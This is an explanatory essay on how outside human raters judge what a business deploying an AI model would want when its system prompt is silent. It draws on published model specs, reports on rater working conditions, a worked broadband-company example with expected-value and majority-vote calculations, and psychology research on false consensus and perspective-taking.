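# How outside raters judge what a business deploying an AI model would want

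## What is a rater asked to judge when an operator's instructions are silent?

Companies like OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to their large language models to other businesses, called operators, which build the models into products such as a shop's help desk, a bank's app or a tutoring service. The operator writes a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before any message from the user, the person who types into the product. System prompts range from a few lines to many pages, but no operator foresees everything users will ask. A gap is a situation the system prompt does not address, and a default is what the model does when no instruction settles the matter.

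When an operator's instructions are silent, some of what the model does can be traced to people who work for neither the operator nor the developer. Developers pay raters, usually through contracting firms, to read an input with two candidate responses and pick the better one. The developer uses a large number of these picks, called preference comparisons, to train a second model, the reward model, which scores responses so that the ones raters picked tend to score higher than the ones they rejected. In the usual formulation, if responses A and B have scores r(A) and r(B), the chance that a rater picks A is 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). If the scores are equal, that chance is 50%, and if A leads by one point, it is about 73%. Training adjusts the scores so that these probabilities fit the recorded picks as closely as possible. The developer then has the original model write new responses, scores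 them with the reward model, and adjusts the original model to make high-scoring responses more likely. In this basic form of the method, the training data includes the rater's pick but not the reason for it.

### What the developers have published on gaps

Developers in several countries now publish documents on how they intend their models to behave, although *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026) points out that little independent guidance exists for writing them. OpenAI's document is called the Model Spec, and Anthropic's is called a constitution. Both matter for rating because developers use such texts when they create and grade training data. OpenAI presented its first Model Spec, in May 2024, partly as guidelines for the people who label its data. The instruction sheets that raters work from are mostly private, so the public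 documents are the best available guide to what a rater is supposed to look for.

OpenAI published the current Model Spec on 29 October 2026. According to its announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the aim is for models to exercise "good judgment" where their instructions do not explicitly cover a situation, while staying faithful to human intent and oversight. OpenAI writes the Spec and sets the outer boundaries. As Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) relays, operators (OpenAI calls them "developers") direct their applications inside those boundaries, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by OpenAI and the operator. The new version also has a subsection on how conversations, memories and other contextual evidence should inform the model's understanding of what people intend.

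*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, by the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), quotes a passage in which OpenAI warns against two opposite mistakes. A model that follows instructions only literally fails in cases nobody fully anticipated, where its abilities are most needed, while one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" substitutes its own judgment for the person's. OpenAI wants the model to consider how the person might respond to relevant information or to a consequence they had overlooked, and to raise such points with them where appropriate. The model should not treat its prediction of what they would eventually decide as a decision they have already made.

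OpenAI wrote that passage mainly about users, then extended the same approach to operators' instructions. The approach is harder to apply to operators because in most chat products nobody from the operator is in the conversation. A model can ask a user what they meant, but the user is unlikely to know what the operator would say. A clarifying question therefore doesn't help much, and the model has to act on an estimate of what the operator would want.

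OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), an earlier version from October 2025, describes the ranking of instructions in more detail, and Mowshowitz finds that the October 2026 update left the ranking fundamentally unchanged. OpenAI's own binding rules come first, then the operator's instructions, then the user's, and last a set of guidelines that context alone can override. The model should follow an instruction's implied intent as well as its wording. If a user's request conflicts with what the operator evidently meant, the model should set the request aside, even if the operator's wording would allow it. Disputes about gaps are often about whether a topic the operator never mentioned falls within what the operator meant. OpenAI also justified giving operators broad latitude by arguing that those who restrict their users too tightly will do worse in an open market.

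OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a default as the assistant's "best guess" when neither the operator nor the user has stated a preference. It acknowledges that the assistant can rely only on what it observes in the current interaction, and rarely knows the user's full situation, what will happen to its output, or what safeguards exist outside the model. Written defaults condense many separate judgment calls into one piece of guidance, which at least makes the model behave similarly across similar prompts.

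Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models likens the operator to an employer whom staff trust within limits. It asks Claude to follow an unusual or restrictive instruction if a legitimate business could plausibly have a reason for it, stated or not. Where the system prompt does not cover a case, Claude should lean towards helping, within the spirit of the prompt, and consider what the operator would most plausibly want. For example, if a user asks a software product's customer-service assistant a general coding question, Claude can usually answer, because the operator would probably be happy for it to help. An operator may restrict what Claude does for users but may not use it to work against them.

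Anthropic gives the model a direction to lean in, while OpenAI puts more weight on not deciding for people. Neither company's text can give the answer for a particular gap in an operator's instructions, because the answer varies from one operator to the next. The worked examples also help less than they might. Mowshowitz's main new criticism of the October version is that in many of its added examples, several considerations all favour the same response, so a reader learns little about difficult cases. The coding question has some of the same weakness, since it is hard to think of a software company that would object.

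OpenAI compares its Spec to a written constitution, which cannot anticipate every case and needs rulings to fill it out. A rater who applies similar guidance where an operator's instructions are silent is making a small ruling of this kind. The rater must estimate what an unfamiliar business would want, generally without being able to contact it.

### The broadband company

Suppose a broadband company deploys a model as a billing assistant and instructs it, in the system prompt, to help customers with questions about bills and payments and to be polite. The system prompt doesn't mention cancelling or rivals. A customer asks how to cancel and whether a particular rival is cheaper. The rater sees the system prompt, the customer's message and two responses. Response A gives the cancellation steps and compares the company's prices with the rival's. Response B gives the same steps and offers a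 call with the company instead of a price comparison.

Both responses tell the customer how to leave, so both probably meet Anthropic's minimum standard. They differ in what else they offer: A includes only the comparison, and B includes only the call. A rater who values the comparison and has no view about the call would pick A, but so would a rater who finds the call pushy and has no view about the comparison. Neither response offers everything to a rater who thinks the company would want both.

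The published guidance reasonably supports either response. One of the five values in OpenAI's current Spec is human agency, which Newsroom America summarises as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, and a customer with both sets of prices is better placed to choose. Anthropic's lean towards helping also supports A, and a question about price is close to a question about a bill. But the company set up this assistant to deal with its own bills, and may well regard a comparison with a competitor as outside the job, just as most employers would not expect a billing clerk to quote a rival's prices. That reading of the prompt's spirit favours B, though nothing in the prompt confirms it.

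Several kinds of information would settle the choice, or come close, and the rater's screen shows none of them:

- The company's policy on departing customers. It may pass all of them to a team with authority to cut their price, in which case the call in response B could be worth money to the customer. Or it may have promised that nobody has to speak to an agent in order to leave.
- Its legal duties. Depending on the country, consumer law may govern how easily a customer can cancel, and advertising law may govern what a company can claim about a competitor's prices. A comparison from the company's own assistant might count as such a claim.
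- Its customers. If most of them are partway through a fixed contract with an exit fee, a lower monthly price elsewhere can mislead. If the rival does not serve their area, the comparison is useless.
- Past complaints. A history of complaints about obstructive cancellation calls would count against pressing a call on anyone. Complaints that an earlier assistant quoted out-of-date prices would count against the comparison.
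- The reason for each instruction. The company may have written "bills and payments" because another department handles cancellations, because bills are what most people ask about, or because its engineers had tested nothing else.

The last item matters more than it may seem to, because what the company wants depends on it and the rater reads the same three words in every case. If another department handles cancellations, the company probably wants the assistant to hand the customer over, and B is closer to that. If the phrase only describes the most common questions, the company never meant it as a limit, and the rater can't learn anything from it about rivals. If the engineers had not tested anything further, the company might want neither response as written and prefer the assistant to give the steps and stop.

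The company may also have no view, perhaps because nobody there has thought about what the assistant should do when a customer asks about a rival. "What the operator wants" then has to mean what the operator would say if someone described the case and gave it the relevant facts. Even then there may be no single answer, because the manager responsible for keeping customers, the company's lawyer and the head of customer service could each say something different. An outsider would also have to know which of them speaks for the company.

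### What the operator wants, what serves the user, what the rater likes

The rater records one choice, which could reflect a judgment of what the operator wants, what serves the user, or what the rater likes. Raters can easily switch between these judgments without noticing, particularly if they are asked only which response is "better".

What the operator wants depends on facts about the business, most of which are listed above, while what serves the user depends on facts about the customer. An accurate comparison helps a customer who is free to switch, but one who acts on it too quickly could owe an exit fee. A call could get the customer a lower price or waste half an hour of their evening. Raters can probably judge the user's interests better than the operator's, since most of them have been somebody's customer. But their own broadband contracts may have different terms from this customer's,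 which the message on the screen doesn't include.

A rater needs no outside facts to judge what they personally like, and this is the only one of the three judgments they can always make with confidence. They may enjoy a fuller answer, or may remember a bad experience with a call of the kind that B offers. Under either company's guidance, the rater's own reaction should carry no weight, except to the extent that it happens to resemble the operator's or the user's.

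Under the guidance, the operator's instructions rank above the user's, within the developer's boundaries. The user's interests still count as evidence of what the operator wants. Most businesses want satisfied customers, so a rater who knows nothing else about an operator can reasonably start by assuming it wants its users to get good help. That inference works well for the coding question. It becomes less reliable as the two sides' interests diverge, and OpenAI notes in the 2025 Spec that users' goals may not align with the operator's. A customer who asks how to cancel and whether a rival is cheaper is close to the extreme case. Here, the fact that a response helps the user is weak evidence that the company would want it, and may even be evidence against it, since a really good comparison is the one most likely to lose the company a customer.

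The preference data doesn't show why a rater picked A. One rater may believe that this company prefers to be open about prices, another may have thought only of the customer, and a third may have found A more thorough.

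## Why do raters know so little about the business?

Somebody at the broadband company knows how it handles departing customers, and an account manager at the AI developer may know too. The rater would learn this only if the intermediary firms passed it on and the rater had time to read it. In many other cases, the company described in the system prompt does not exist, so there is nothing to pass on.

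### Contracting firms and secrecy

The contracting firms include platforms such as Mercor, Surge and Outlier. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes them as middlemen that recruit coders, lawyers, journalists and other professionals to train models for companies like OpenAI and Meta. Joseph Cox's *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (2026), an article on the news site 404 Media, reports that some of OpenAI's projects involve more than ten thousand contractors, according to an internal document he obtained.

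Some chains are longer. Google buys rating from GlobalLogic, a Hitachi subsidiary that finds part of its workforce through at least seven staffing firms. That count comes from *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a study of US data workers by AWU-CWA, a union of Google staff and contractors, and TechEquity, a campaign group. The Christian Science Monitor reported in June 2024 that about 90 outside contractors were recruiting raters, many of them competing for GlobalLogic's business.

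*Ghost Workers*, which the Alphabet Workers Union (2025) released on 30 September 2025, has the most detailed figures on these jobs. It draws on a survey of 160 workers and interviews with 15 of them, conducted between April and July 2025. The workers had 28 employers and a wide range of job titles, and not all of them compare chatbot responses. The union circulated the survey on social media and through worker networks, which probably attracted people with grievances. The percentages are therefore only rough indications of what is common across the workforce.

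If a rater wanted to ask the broadband company about its cancellation policy, the question would have to go up through a staffing firm, a contracting firm and the developer, and the answer would have to come back the same way. Workers in the study had trouble getting answers to much simpler questions. One, at a staffing firm that supplies GlobalLogic, never found out what her employer's performance metrics were for. Only 14% of respondents said the standards for keeping their job were completely clear. Turnover adds to the problem. The median respondent had been with their employer for a year, and when raters leave, they take anything they have learned about a client with them.

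Contracts also restrict what people in the chain may tell each other. Mercor's contractors work in secret under heavy non-disclosure agreements, according to Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026). Such agreements mostly stop raters from sharing information, but they also make it harder for raters to learn about the business. A rater could not show the two responses to a friend in telecoms and ask which one a broadband company would prefer. Nor could they ask a chatbot, because Mercor's contracts strictly prohibit using language models to complete projects, the company told Cox.

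Developers owe confidentiality to operators. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* treat everything that a business customer and its users submit, along with the model's responses, as the customer's confidential information. Anthropic may share it only with employees, agents and advisers who need to know it and have accepted equally strict duties of confidentiality. A contracted rater might count as an agent, but Anthropic may use the information only to exercise its rights and perform its obligations under the agreement. The same protection covers anything else that a reasonable person would understand to be confidential, which could include a company's reasons for an instruction. If the broadband company explained its retention strategy to an account manager, Anthropic would need the company's agreement before sending the explanation to thousands of contractors.

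### A few minutes per item

Even a well-informed chain would be of limited use to a rater who has five minutes for a task. In the AWU-CWA and TechEquity survey, 69% of respondents had to meet an average estimated time for each task, and more than half of those said the time was often too short to do the task accurately. A third skipped tasks or passed them on every week for that reason. One worker described doing the same thing all day, with five minutes per task. Another, formerly at Outlier, recalled having five minutes to read and grade something as long as an essay.

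A rater who reads 240 words a minute can read 1,200 words in five minutes. A two-page system prompt, a short conversation and two 300-word responses would take up nearly all of that time, leaving little to think about the operator. Time limits vary between projects. A freelance journalist who rates for Outlier told Nieman Lab that most of her work came in 30-minute blocks, which would leave time to look up a company if the item named a real one.

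The way firms pay for tasks discourages raters from looking things up. A worker at Telus, another contracting firm, said that anyone who took ten minutes over a five-minute task was paid for five. At the survey's median wage of $15 an hour, the extra five minutes would cost the rater $1.25. Some Outlier tasks had a time limit, and workers who exceeded it got nothing. A quarter of the survey's respondents relied on public assistance, so these sums matter to them. Managers also asked for faster work. According to Futurism's account of the Guardian's 2025 investigation of Google's raters, one rater described pressure to speed up while she worked on answers about chemotherapy for bladder cancer.

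Most office workers learn what their employer wants by handling hundreds of cases and hearing about the ones they got wrong. Raters get little of this practice or feedback. A project divides the work into separate items, and the next item may concern a different business or none at all. One GlobalLogic worker had become good at judging a model's accuracy and tone, but was then given completely different tasks each day. Workers on several platforms said that firms rejected their work without telling them why. Cox found that guidance in OpenAI's projects told the people who check raters' work not to explain to raters why they suspected them of using AI, since that would make it easier to hide.

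Training fills few of these gaps. Only 15% of the surveyed workers called their training highly effective, and only 13% said they always had adequate training for their tasks. A GlobalLogic worker in Texas described having to reach 97% accuracy using shared documents that did not cover the range of responses she had to rate. A fact-checker in Florida complained that instructions were revised three or four times in quick succession, and guessed that poor instructions caused three-quarters of all unusable work. Instructions revised that often are unlikely to explain an individual operator's business.

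Some raters stop trying. One contractor told Cox they had used AI for "a little boost" and lost the job over it. Another, who had trained models for various companies, admitted to choosing at random or deliberately picking the worst response. These two anonymous accounts don't show how common this is, although a third contractor said that firms caught and dismissed people for using AI all the time. Random choices reflect no opinion about the operator, but when a rater chooses with a chatbot's help, the developer records the chatbot's assumptions as a human's.

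### The GlobalLogic rule

Under GlobalLogic's earlier guidelines, contractors rating Google's Gemini models were to skip any task that required "critical expertise" they lacked, in a subject such as coding or mathematics. Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* recounts a December 2024 report by the news site TechCrunch that a new version reversed this. Raters "should not skip prompts that require specialized domain knowledge", but should rate the parts they understood and add a note that the subject was outside their knowledge. They could still skip an item if much of the information was missing, or if it contained harmful content that required a special consent form.

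One contractor objected that raters had been allowed to skip items so that someone better qualified could rate them. Google replied that raters give useful feedback on style and format as well as content, and that the new wording asked them to rate only what they understood. It added that the ratings "do not directly impact our algorithms" and are used in aggregate to measure how well its systems are working. Google gave the Guardian much the same answer in 2025.

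If Google's description is right, these ratings influence Gemini's behaviour less than the preference comparisons that train a reward model. They could still have an indirect effect, which the word "directly" does not rule out, for instance if Google used the aggregate scores to decide which version of a model to release. Google's point about partial ratings is also reasonable for a mathematics question, where a layperson can see that a response is badly laid out and leave the proof to somebody else.

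Rating "the parts you understand" works less well for a choice like the one between the broadband company's two responses. A rater can judge the tone and completeness of both but doesn't know whether the company wants its assistant to discuss rivals. The rater therefore chooses on tone and completeness, which matter less here. The old rule would not have helped much either, because while an item about contract law can go to a lawyer, no colleague knows this company's policy on departing customers.

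### Why real operators' data is scarce

Raters do read large numbers of real conversations. *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) describes hundreds of contractors who rate and critique ChatGPT's replies to its users. The contractors don't see usernames, and OpenAI tries to remove personal details beforehand. Anthropic confirmed to Cox that it also uses human review. The Outlier rater who spoke to Nieman Lab also worked on real, anonymised chats from products such as ChatGPT and Meta AI.

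These are the developers' own consumer products, however. OpenAI is both the developer and the operator of ChatGPT, so it can tell its raters what it wants. The broadband company's conversations fall under different terms. Anthropic promises its commercial customers that it "may not train models on Customer Content", which includes whatever the business submits, and so covers its system prompt. According to Terms.Law, a commentator's comparison of AI companies' terms, Anthropic does train on consumer chats unless the user switches this off.

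OpenAI has had a similar policy for businesses since March 2023, when it stopped training on data sent through its API unless the customer opts in. Under its 2025 terms for the Gemini API, Google could not use paying customers' prompts, explicitly including their system instructions, to improve its products. On the free tier, Google could use what developers submitted, and human reviewers could read it. A system prompt from the free tier has a real author, but that author may well be trying out an idea and have no customers yet.

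Businesses can choose to share more. An archived version of Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* describes a Development Partner Program, in which customers turn on a setting that lets Anthropic train on what they submit. Anthropic may also use any feedback that customers volunteer. But companies that opt in are unlikely to be typical. Banks and hospitals have strong reasons to refuse, and an outsider would find their wishes particularly hard to guess. Even with permission, the developer would get the system prompt and the conversations, but not the reasons behind the prompt.

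The terms protect operators' secrets, and few operators would want them changed. But they also mean that little of the material raters see comes from the operators whose wishes they have to estimate, so developers need to get system prompts from somewhere else.

### Invented operators

OpenAI faced a version of this problem early on. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT that OpenAI trained with the help of about 40 contractors. Most of the prompts for its reward model came from people using OpenAI's Playground, a web page for experimenting with the models. OpenAI left out data from customers who were running the models in real products. The contractors wrote about a fifth of the prompts themselves, including some that OpenAI asked them to base on uses companies had described when applying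 for access.

The paper acknowledged that the contractors could misread what users meant, because they had not written the prompts themselves. The problem then concerned users, since operators and system prompts did not yet have their present roles. It is greater with operators, because a user's prompt usually states what the user wants at that moment, while a system prompt has to cover thousands of conversations that its author never sees.

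To teach Llama 3 to follow system prompts, Meta asked annotators to write their own, hold conversations with the model under them, and judge how consistently it followed the instructions. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives the example of a prompt that sets up a cheerful assistant to plan meals for busy families. When annotators judge responses to their own prompts, their judgments can reflect what the prompt's writer intended. But the writer of this prompt has only imagined a meal-planning service, and has never had a complaint from a parent about an ingredient or a lawyer's advice about allergies.

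More recent methods can leave people out altogether. In *Kimi K2* (2025), the Chinese company Moonshot AI described creating thousands of artificial agents, each with a synthetic system prompt and a different set of tools. Language models then played the users, and another model judged the results against a rubric, a written list of what a good result should contain. Moonshot used this method to produce examples of successful tool use, not preference comparisons between two responses. Still, the businesses in such data are invented, and the results are judged against the rubric rather than what a real business wants.

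Advisor Perspectives reports that Mercor's human contractors also sometimes write the rubrics that developers use to teach models and evaluate their responses. If a contractor believes a company would want price comparisons and writes that into a rubric, every response scored with the rubric is judged by that belief.

Inventing operators does little harm when the system prompt makes the right response clear. If an imaginary company tells its assistant to answer only in French, anyone who reads French can check whether it did. Meta's annotators mostly tested this kind of obedience. Synthetic prompts are also cheap, contain no confidential information, and let a developer cover situations that few real customers have encountered yet.

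If a rater made up the broadband company for a customer service exercise and didn't specify whether it has a team for departing customers or a history of complaints about pushy calls, those questions have no answer. Two raters who disagree about the price comparison have no one to ask. The firm that employs them can measure how often raters agree, but not why. If nine out of ten pick response B, they may have read the prompt carefully or they may share a hunch about broadband companies, and nothing in the exercise would show which.

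A developer could fairly reply that it wants a default that suits the real businesses that will write similar prompts, which gives "what the operator would want" a factual meaning again. If 70 of every 100 broadband companies with such a prompt would prefer response B, then B is the better default, even if the company in the exercise is imaginary. This seems the most sensible way to interpret the rater's task. But somebody would have to ask real companies to find that number. A rater who knows such companies only as a customer has to guess, and adding more raters does not help if they all guess from that same experience.

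Some developers are looking for material from real work requests. Hills, in *OpenAI Asks Contractors to Upload Real Past Work Samples*, summarises a January 2026 report in WIRED magazine that OpenAI asks contractors for work from their past or present jobs, together with the original request from a manager or client. OpenAI wants to use the samples to test its agents. The contractor who uploads a sample probably remembers a lot about what that manager liked, but anyone else who grades a model's attempt has only the written request and the finished work. These are still better evidence of what someone wanted than an invented prompt.

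### The missing instruction sheets

Outsiders can't easily tell how much leading developers do to make up for all this, because the developers' current rating instructions for system prompts are private. OpenAI printed excerpts from its labelling instructions in the InstructGPT paper, but four years later, outsiders know about its current guidance largely from leaks. The documents Cox saw cover making ChatGPT less sycophantic and stopping it from presenting itself as human, and he later reported the rules against using AI.

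Published descriptions of training do not make clear what developers usually tell raters. A developer might give them a page of background on each operator, real or invented, tell them to skip items where the operator's wishes are unclear, or ask only which response is better. The descriptions also do not make clear whether raters can tell if a system prompt came from a business, another contractor or a model.

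## What do raters assume when they do not know the business?

A rater who can't find out what the broadband company wants still has to pick a response. Most raters probably choose by intuition. But even a rater who had plenty of time and set their own tastes aside would have to base the choice on some belief about what such companies tend to want.

### The pick as a bet

Suppose there are only two kinds of broadband company. An open company is happy for its assistant to compare its prices with a rival's, while a guarded company wants its assistant to avoid discussing rivals. Response A includes the comparison, and response B offers a call instead. On a scale from 0 to 1, the open company values A at 1 and B at 0.4, while the guarded company values A at 0 and B at 0.8. All the numbers in this example are illustrative.

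Let p be the rater's estimate of the chance that the company is open. The expected value of a response is its value to each kind of company, weighted by the chance of that kind:

- A: p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p
- B: p × 0.4 + (1 − p) × 0.8 = 0.8 − 0.4p

The rater should pick A if p, the probability that the company is open, is greater than 0.8 − 0.4p, which simplifies to p > 4/7, or about 0.57. The threshold is above one half because giving A to a guarded company loses 0.8, while giving B to an open one loses 0.6.

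A rater who puts p at 0.7 values A at 0.70 and B at 0.52, so picking A is sensible given that belief. But if only 30% of such companies are really open, A is worth 0.30 on average and B is worth 0.68, which means the rater has picked the response worth less than half as much.

A rater can also misjudge how much companies mind the comparison. Suppose someone knows that only 30% are open, but thinks a guarded company would value B just 0.2 above A. For this rater the threshold drops to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.6), or 25%, so they pick A too. A third rater might never consider the company and pick the response they would like as a customer, which has the same result as believing every company shares their taste.

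### When more raters help

Researchers often collect several judgments on each item and go with the majority. This works well against individual error, such as when one rater misreads the prompt or another is tired, and such error is common. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how chatbots should use what they remember about people, ten participants compared the same pairs of responses again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They favoured the same response in only 68% of 75 comparisons, even though they were choosing the answer they would prefer to receive themselves and didn't have to guess anyone else's wishes.

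A majority vote does much less to correct an error that the raters share. The table compares two groups of raters judging the broadband company when the true share of open companies is 30%. In each group, the raters' beliefs follow a bell curve, and any rater whose belief is above 0.57 picks A, the worse response.

| Raters' beliefs about the share of open companies | One rater picks A | Majority of three picks A | Majority of five picks A |
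|---|---|---|---|
| Centred on 0.3, standard deviation 0.2 | 9% | 2% | 0.6% |
| Centred on 0.7, standard deviation 0.1 | 90% | 97% | 99% |

Raters in the first group disagree a lot but are right on average, so their errors mostly cancel out. Raters in the second group agree more closely but err in the same direction, so extra votes mainly outvote the occasional rater who picked B. A thousand of them would give a very precise estimate of 0.7, which would still be 0.4 too high.

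Throwing out items on which raters disagree doesn't help either. *BenchPreS* (2026), a test of whether chatbots apply a user's stored preferences only where appropriate, kept an item only if all three annotators agreed. That is a reasonable way to remove borderline cases, such as whether an unusual format suits a formal letter. If a developer applied the same rule to the second group of raters, about 73% of items like the broadband one would survive, and in practically all of them the raters would have unanimously chosen A.

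Extra raters can still help when they share a bias. People tend to miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) tested whether crowds of three, five and seven would correct this bias when labelling images for something that was sometimes common and sometimes rare. The crowds mostly made fewer errors than individuals, but their answers still clearly showed the bias. They probably did better because most individuals were right about most images. A majority vote strengthens whichever answer more than half of the raters already favour, which in the broadband example is the wrong one.

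Even inconsistent raters can share some leanings. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that annotators often have no real opinion on what they are rating and form one on the spot from whatever cues are available. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains models on preference comparisons.) In two datasets, the researchers found that inconsistent answers leaned in particular directions instead of scattering evenly. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. Judging harm is different from judging a company's wishes, but few raters can have a settled opinion on how a broadband company should treat a departing customer, so they may well depend on cues even more.

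### Where a shared belief could come from

Nobody seems to have asked raters what share of companies they think are open about rivals' prices. The 0.7 in the example could just as well be 0.2, in which case raters would be too cautious on behalf of companies that are mostly open. Several things could bias many raters in the same direction, though the strength of the evidence for them varies widely.

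The best-supported answer is that raters draw on their experience as customers, which nearly all of them have, and customers like to get an answer. Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, asked 480 people to judge a chatbot's replies to a series of requests, imagining a harmless or malicious motive for each. People preferred full answers whatever their assigned motive. A vague, partial answer drew less than half as much negative reaction as a flat refusal. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), participants were more satisfied with made-up answers than with refusals, and most satisfied with genuine ones.

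Response B leaves half of the customer's question unanswered, so raters who judge as customers probably lean towards A. But participants in both studies judged as users and were not asked what the business behind the chatbot would have wanted. A rater could know that customers like comparisons and still expect the company to object to them.

Raters may also draw assumptions from general-purpose chatbots, though this is more speculative. ChatGPT will readily discuss which broadband provider is cheaper, and a rater who uses such assistants all day may come to see this as normal for any assistant. Zheng and colleagues found that whether a reply matched people's expectations explained more of their judgments than the motive did, so expectations do seem to matter, but it is conjecture that general chatbots set raters' expectations of a billing assistant. *PrivacyAlign* (2026), a project on how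 AI agents should handle personal information, guarded against a more direct influence by showing annotators an AI's comparison of the two responses only after they had recorded their own choice and explanation.

National norms may also affect what raters assume. A rater from a country where companies routinely name their competitors in advertisements might find a price comparison unremarkable, while one from elsewhere might find it aggressive. The nearest evidence is in *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), which found that outside annotators identified the emotions in a piece of writing better when they were demographically similar to its author. This suggests that people draw on their own background when they judge others, although judging a writer's emotions is very different from judging a company's policies.

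Raters' guesses about legal risk may affect their choices, but this is pure conjecture, and even the direction is unclear. One rater may avoid the comparison because it sounds like advertising that could get the company sued. Another may avoid the call because they half remember that companies must make it easy to cancel. If both guesses are common, their effects could offset each other.

### Taking one's own choice as typical

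People generally don't separate what they want from what they think others want, a tendency psychologists have studied since at least the 1930s. This makes raters' experience as customers matter more than it otherwise would.

Ross, Greene and House ran the best-known experiments, reported in *The "False Consensus Effect"* (1977). They gave each of 320 Stanford undergraduates one of four short stories that ended in a choice between two actions. In one, a man outside a supermarket asks whether you like shopping there, then tells you that your answer was filmed and asks you to sign a release so the chain can use it in a commercial. The students estimated what percentage of their peers would sign, then said what they would do themselves. The average estimate was 76% among students who would sign and 57% among those who would refuse. Across all four stories, students who chose the first option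 estimated that 66% of their peers would choose it, compared with an estimate of 49% from students who rejected it.

Hypothetical choices have no consequences, so the researchers also asked 80 students to walk around campus for half an hour wearing a sandwich board that read "Eat at Joe's" or "Repent". The 48 who agreed thought 62% of others would agree, while the 32 who refused thought only 33% would.

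This finding has held up in replication, while many other well-known findings in psychology have shrunk or vanished. In *Many Labs 2* (Klein and colleagues, 2018), a large replication project, 7,205 people read the supermarket story. Those who would sign thought 69% of others would too, while those who would refuse thought 43% would. The gap was wider than in the original study. For a story about contesting a speeding ticket, read by 7,827 people, the figures were 72% and 49%.

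Gaps of this size would be enough to determine raters' choices in the broadband example. Suppose that raters who would want the comparison as customers think 69% of companies are open, and raters who would not want it think 43% are. The 57% threshold lies between these estimates, so every rater picks the response they would have liked for themselves, even while sincerely trying to judge what the company would want. The developer then learns the raters' own preferences instead of what operators would want. However, beliefs about supermarket shoppers are only a rough guide to the size of the gap, and with different values for A and B the threshold might lie outside it.

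The students' estimates may have been reasonable. Someone who knows nothing about their peers except what they would do themselves has a sample of one, which is still some evidence. If every percentage from 0 to 100 seemed equally likely beforehand, a person who would sign should estimate that two-thirds of others would sign, and a person who would refuse should estimate one-third. That gap is wider than any between the averages above. This reasoning does not apply to a rater, because the rater's preference is a sample from the wrong population. It is reasonable evidence about other customers but weak evidence about broadband companies.

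Ross and colleagues also found that students drew stronger conclusions about the personality of people who chose differently from themselves. Similarly, a rater who would welcome the comparison might assume that a company that avoids it is unusually secretive, and so fail to consider that most companies might avoid it.

### Imagining the company

An obvious remedy is to tell raters to put themselves in the other party's position. *PrivacyAlign* does a version of this, requiring annotators to justify their choice by what would feel invasive or unnecessary to the person whose information is at stake. An automated audit then checks that the explanation is specific, matches the choice and is accurate about the text, but it is instructed not to decide what the right answer was. An explanation can therefore pass every check even if the person would not have minded.

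Marketing managers predict what other people want as part of their job, but their own preferences can influence those predictions. Hattula, Herzog and colleagues (2015), in *Managerial Empathy Facilitates Egocentric Predictions of Consumer Preferences*, ran four studies with 480 experienced managers, covering product development, advertising, pricing and celebrity endorsement. As Hattula later described the design, the managers first gave their own opinion of a product or campaign. Half of them then described a typical consumer and imagined that person's thoughts and reactions, before everyone predicted what consumers would want. The managers who had imagined a consumer relied more on their own preferences than the others did. Hattula's explanation is that managers are consumers too, and the exercise reminds them of their own shopping habits. In two of the studies, the managers also received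 market research, and the more empathetic managers gave it less weight.

Raters are in the reverse position, as customers trying to imagine a business. Most have never been broadband executives, so the exercise has no such experience to bring to mind and might not have the same effect. It might still backfire if a rater considers the customer's needs before the company's, since they would already be thinking as a customer. More hopefully, managers relied less on their own preferences when the researchers explicitly told them to set these aside. A developer could easily add that instruction to its guidelines.

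Relying less on their own preferences does not necessarily make raters right, however. *Perspective Mistaking* (Eyal, Steffel and Epley, 2018) reports 25 experiments on whether imagining another person's point of view makes people more accurate about it. Imagining it did not improve accuracy, although about two-thirds of 336 people who were given descriptions of eight of the tests predicted that it would. In the first 15 experiments, on tasks such as reading strangers' faces and spotting lies, people who tried to adopt the other person's perspective were slightly less accurate than people with no special instructions. In the next nine, on predicting the tastes and opinions of partners and strangers, imagining the other person's perspective made no difference on some measures and made people slightly less accurate on another.

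In the last experiment, one partner in each of 104 couples predicted the other's answers to 20 opinion statements on a seven-point scale. Predictors who used whatever method they liked got an average of 4.9 answers exactly right. Those who first spent five minutes writing about a day in their partner's life as if they were living it got 4.0. A third group, new to this experiment, spent the five minutes asking their partner about the statements and got 8.6. The difference between 4.9 and 4.0 could be chance, but the predictions of those who imagined their partner's day were significantly further off on average.

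Unsurprisingly, people do better after hearing the answers, but predictors who could ask about only half of the statements improved only on that half. This is partly because the researchers had picked unrelated statements, but it suggests that learning one fact about a company will help with another question only if the two are connected. On average, people thought they had about 14 exactly right when they had 6, and those who had asked were not significantly more confident than those who had imagined. *Through a looking glass darkly*, a later review by two of the three researchers, concludes that asking is the most widely effective method and that people seem largely unable to notice when they are using an effective method.

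Imagining made Hattula's managers more self-centred, while Eyal and colleagues found that, if anything, it made people a little less so. This conflict matters less to a rater than it might seem, because imagining the broadband company gives them no facts about it. Even a rater who sets their own taste aside has to replace it with something, perhaps a general idea of how big companies behave.

### Raters with guidelines

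None of these experiments involved paid raters working from a developer's guidelines. The effect appears reliably in students, large online samples and professionals, so raters probably show it too. Its size among raters is unknown, and there are reasons to expect it to be either smaller or larger than in those groups.

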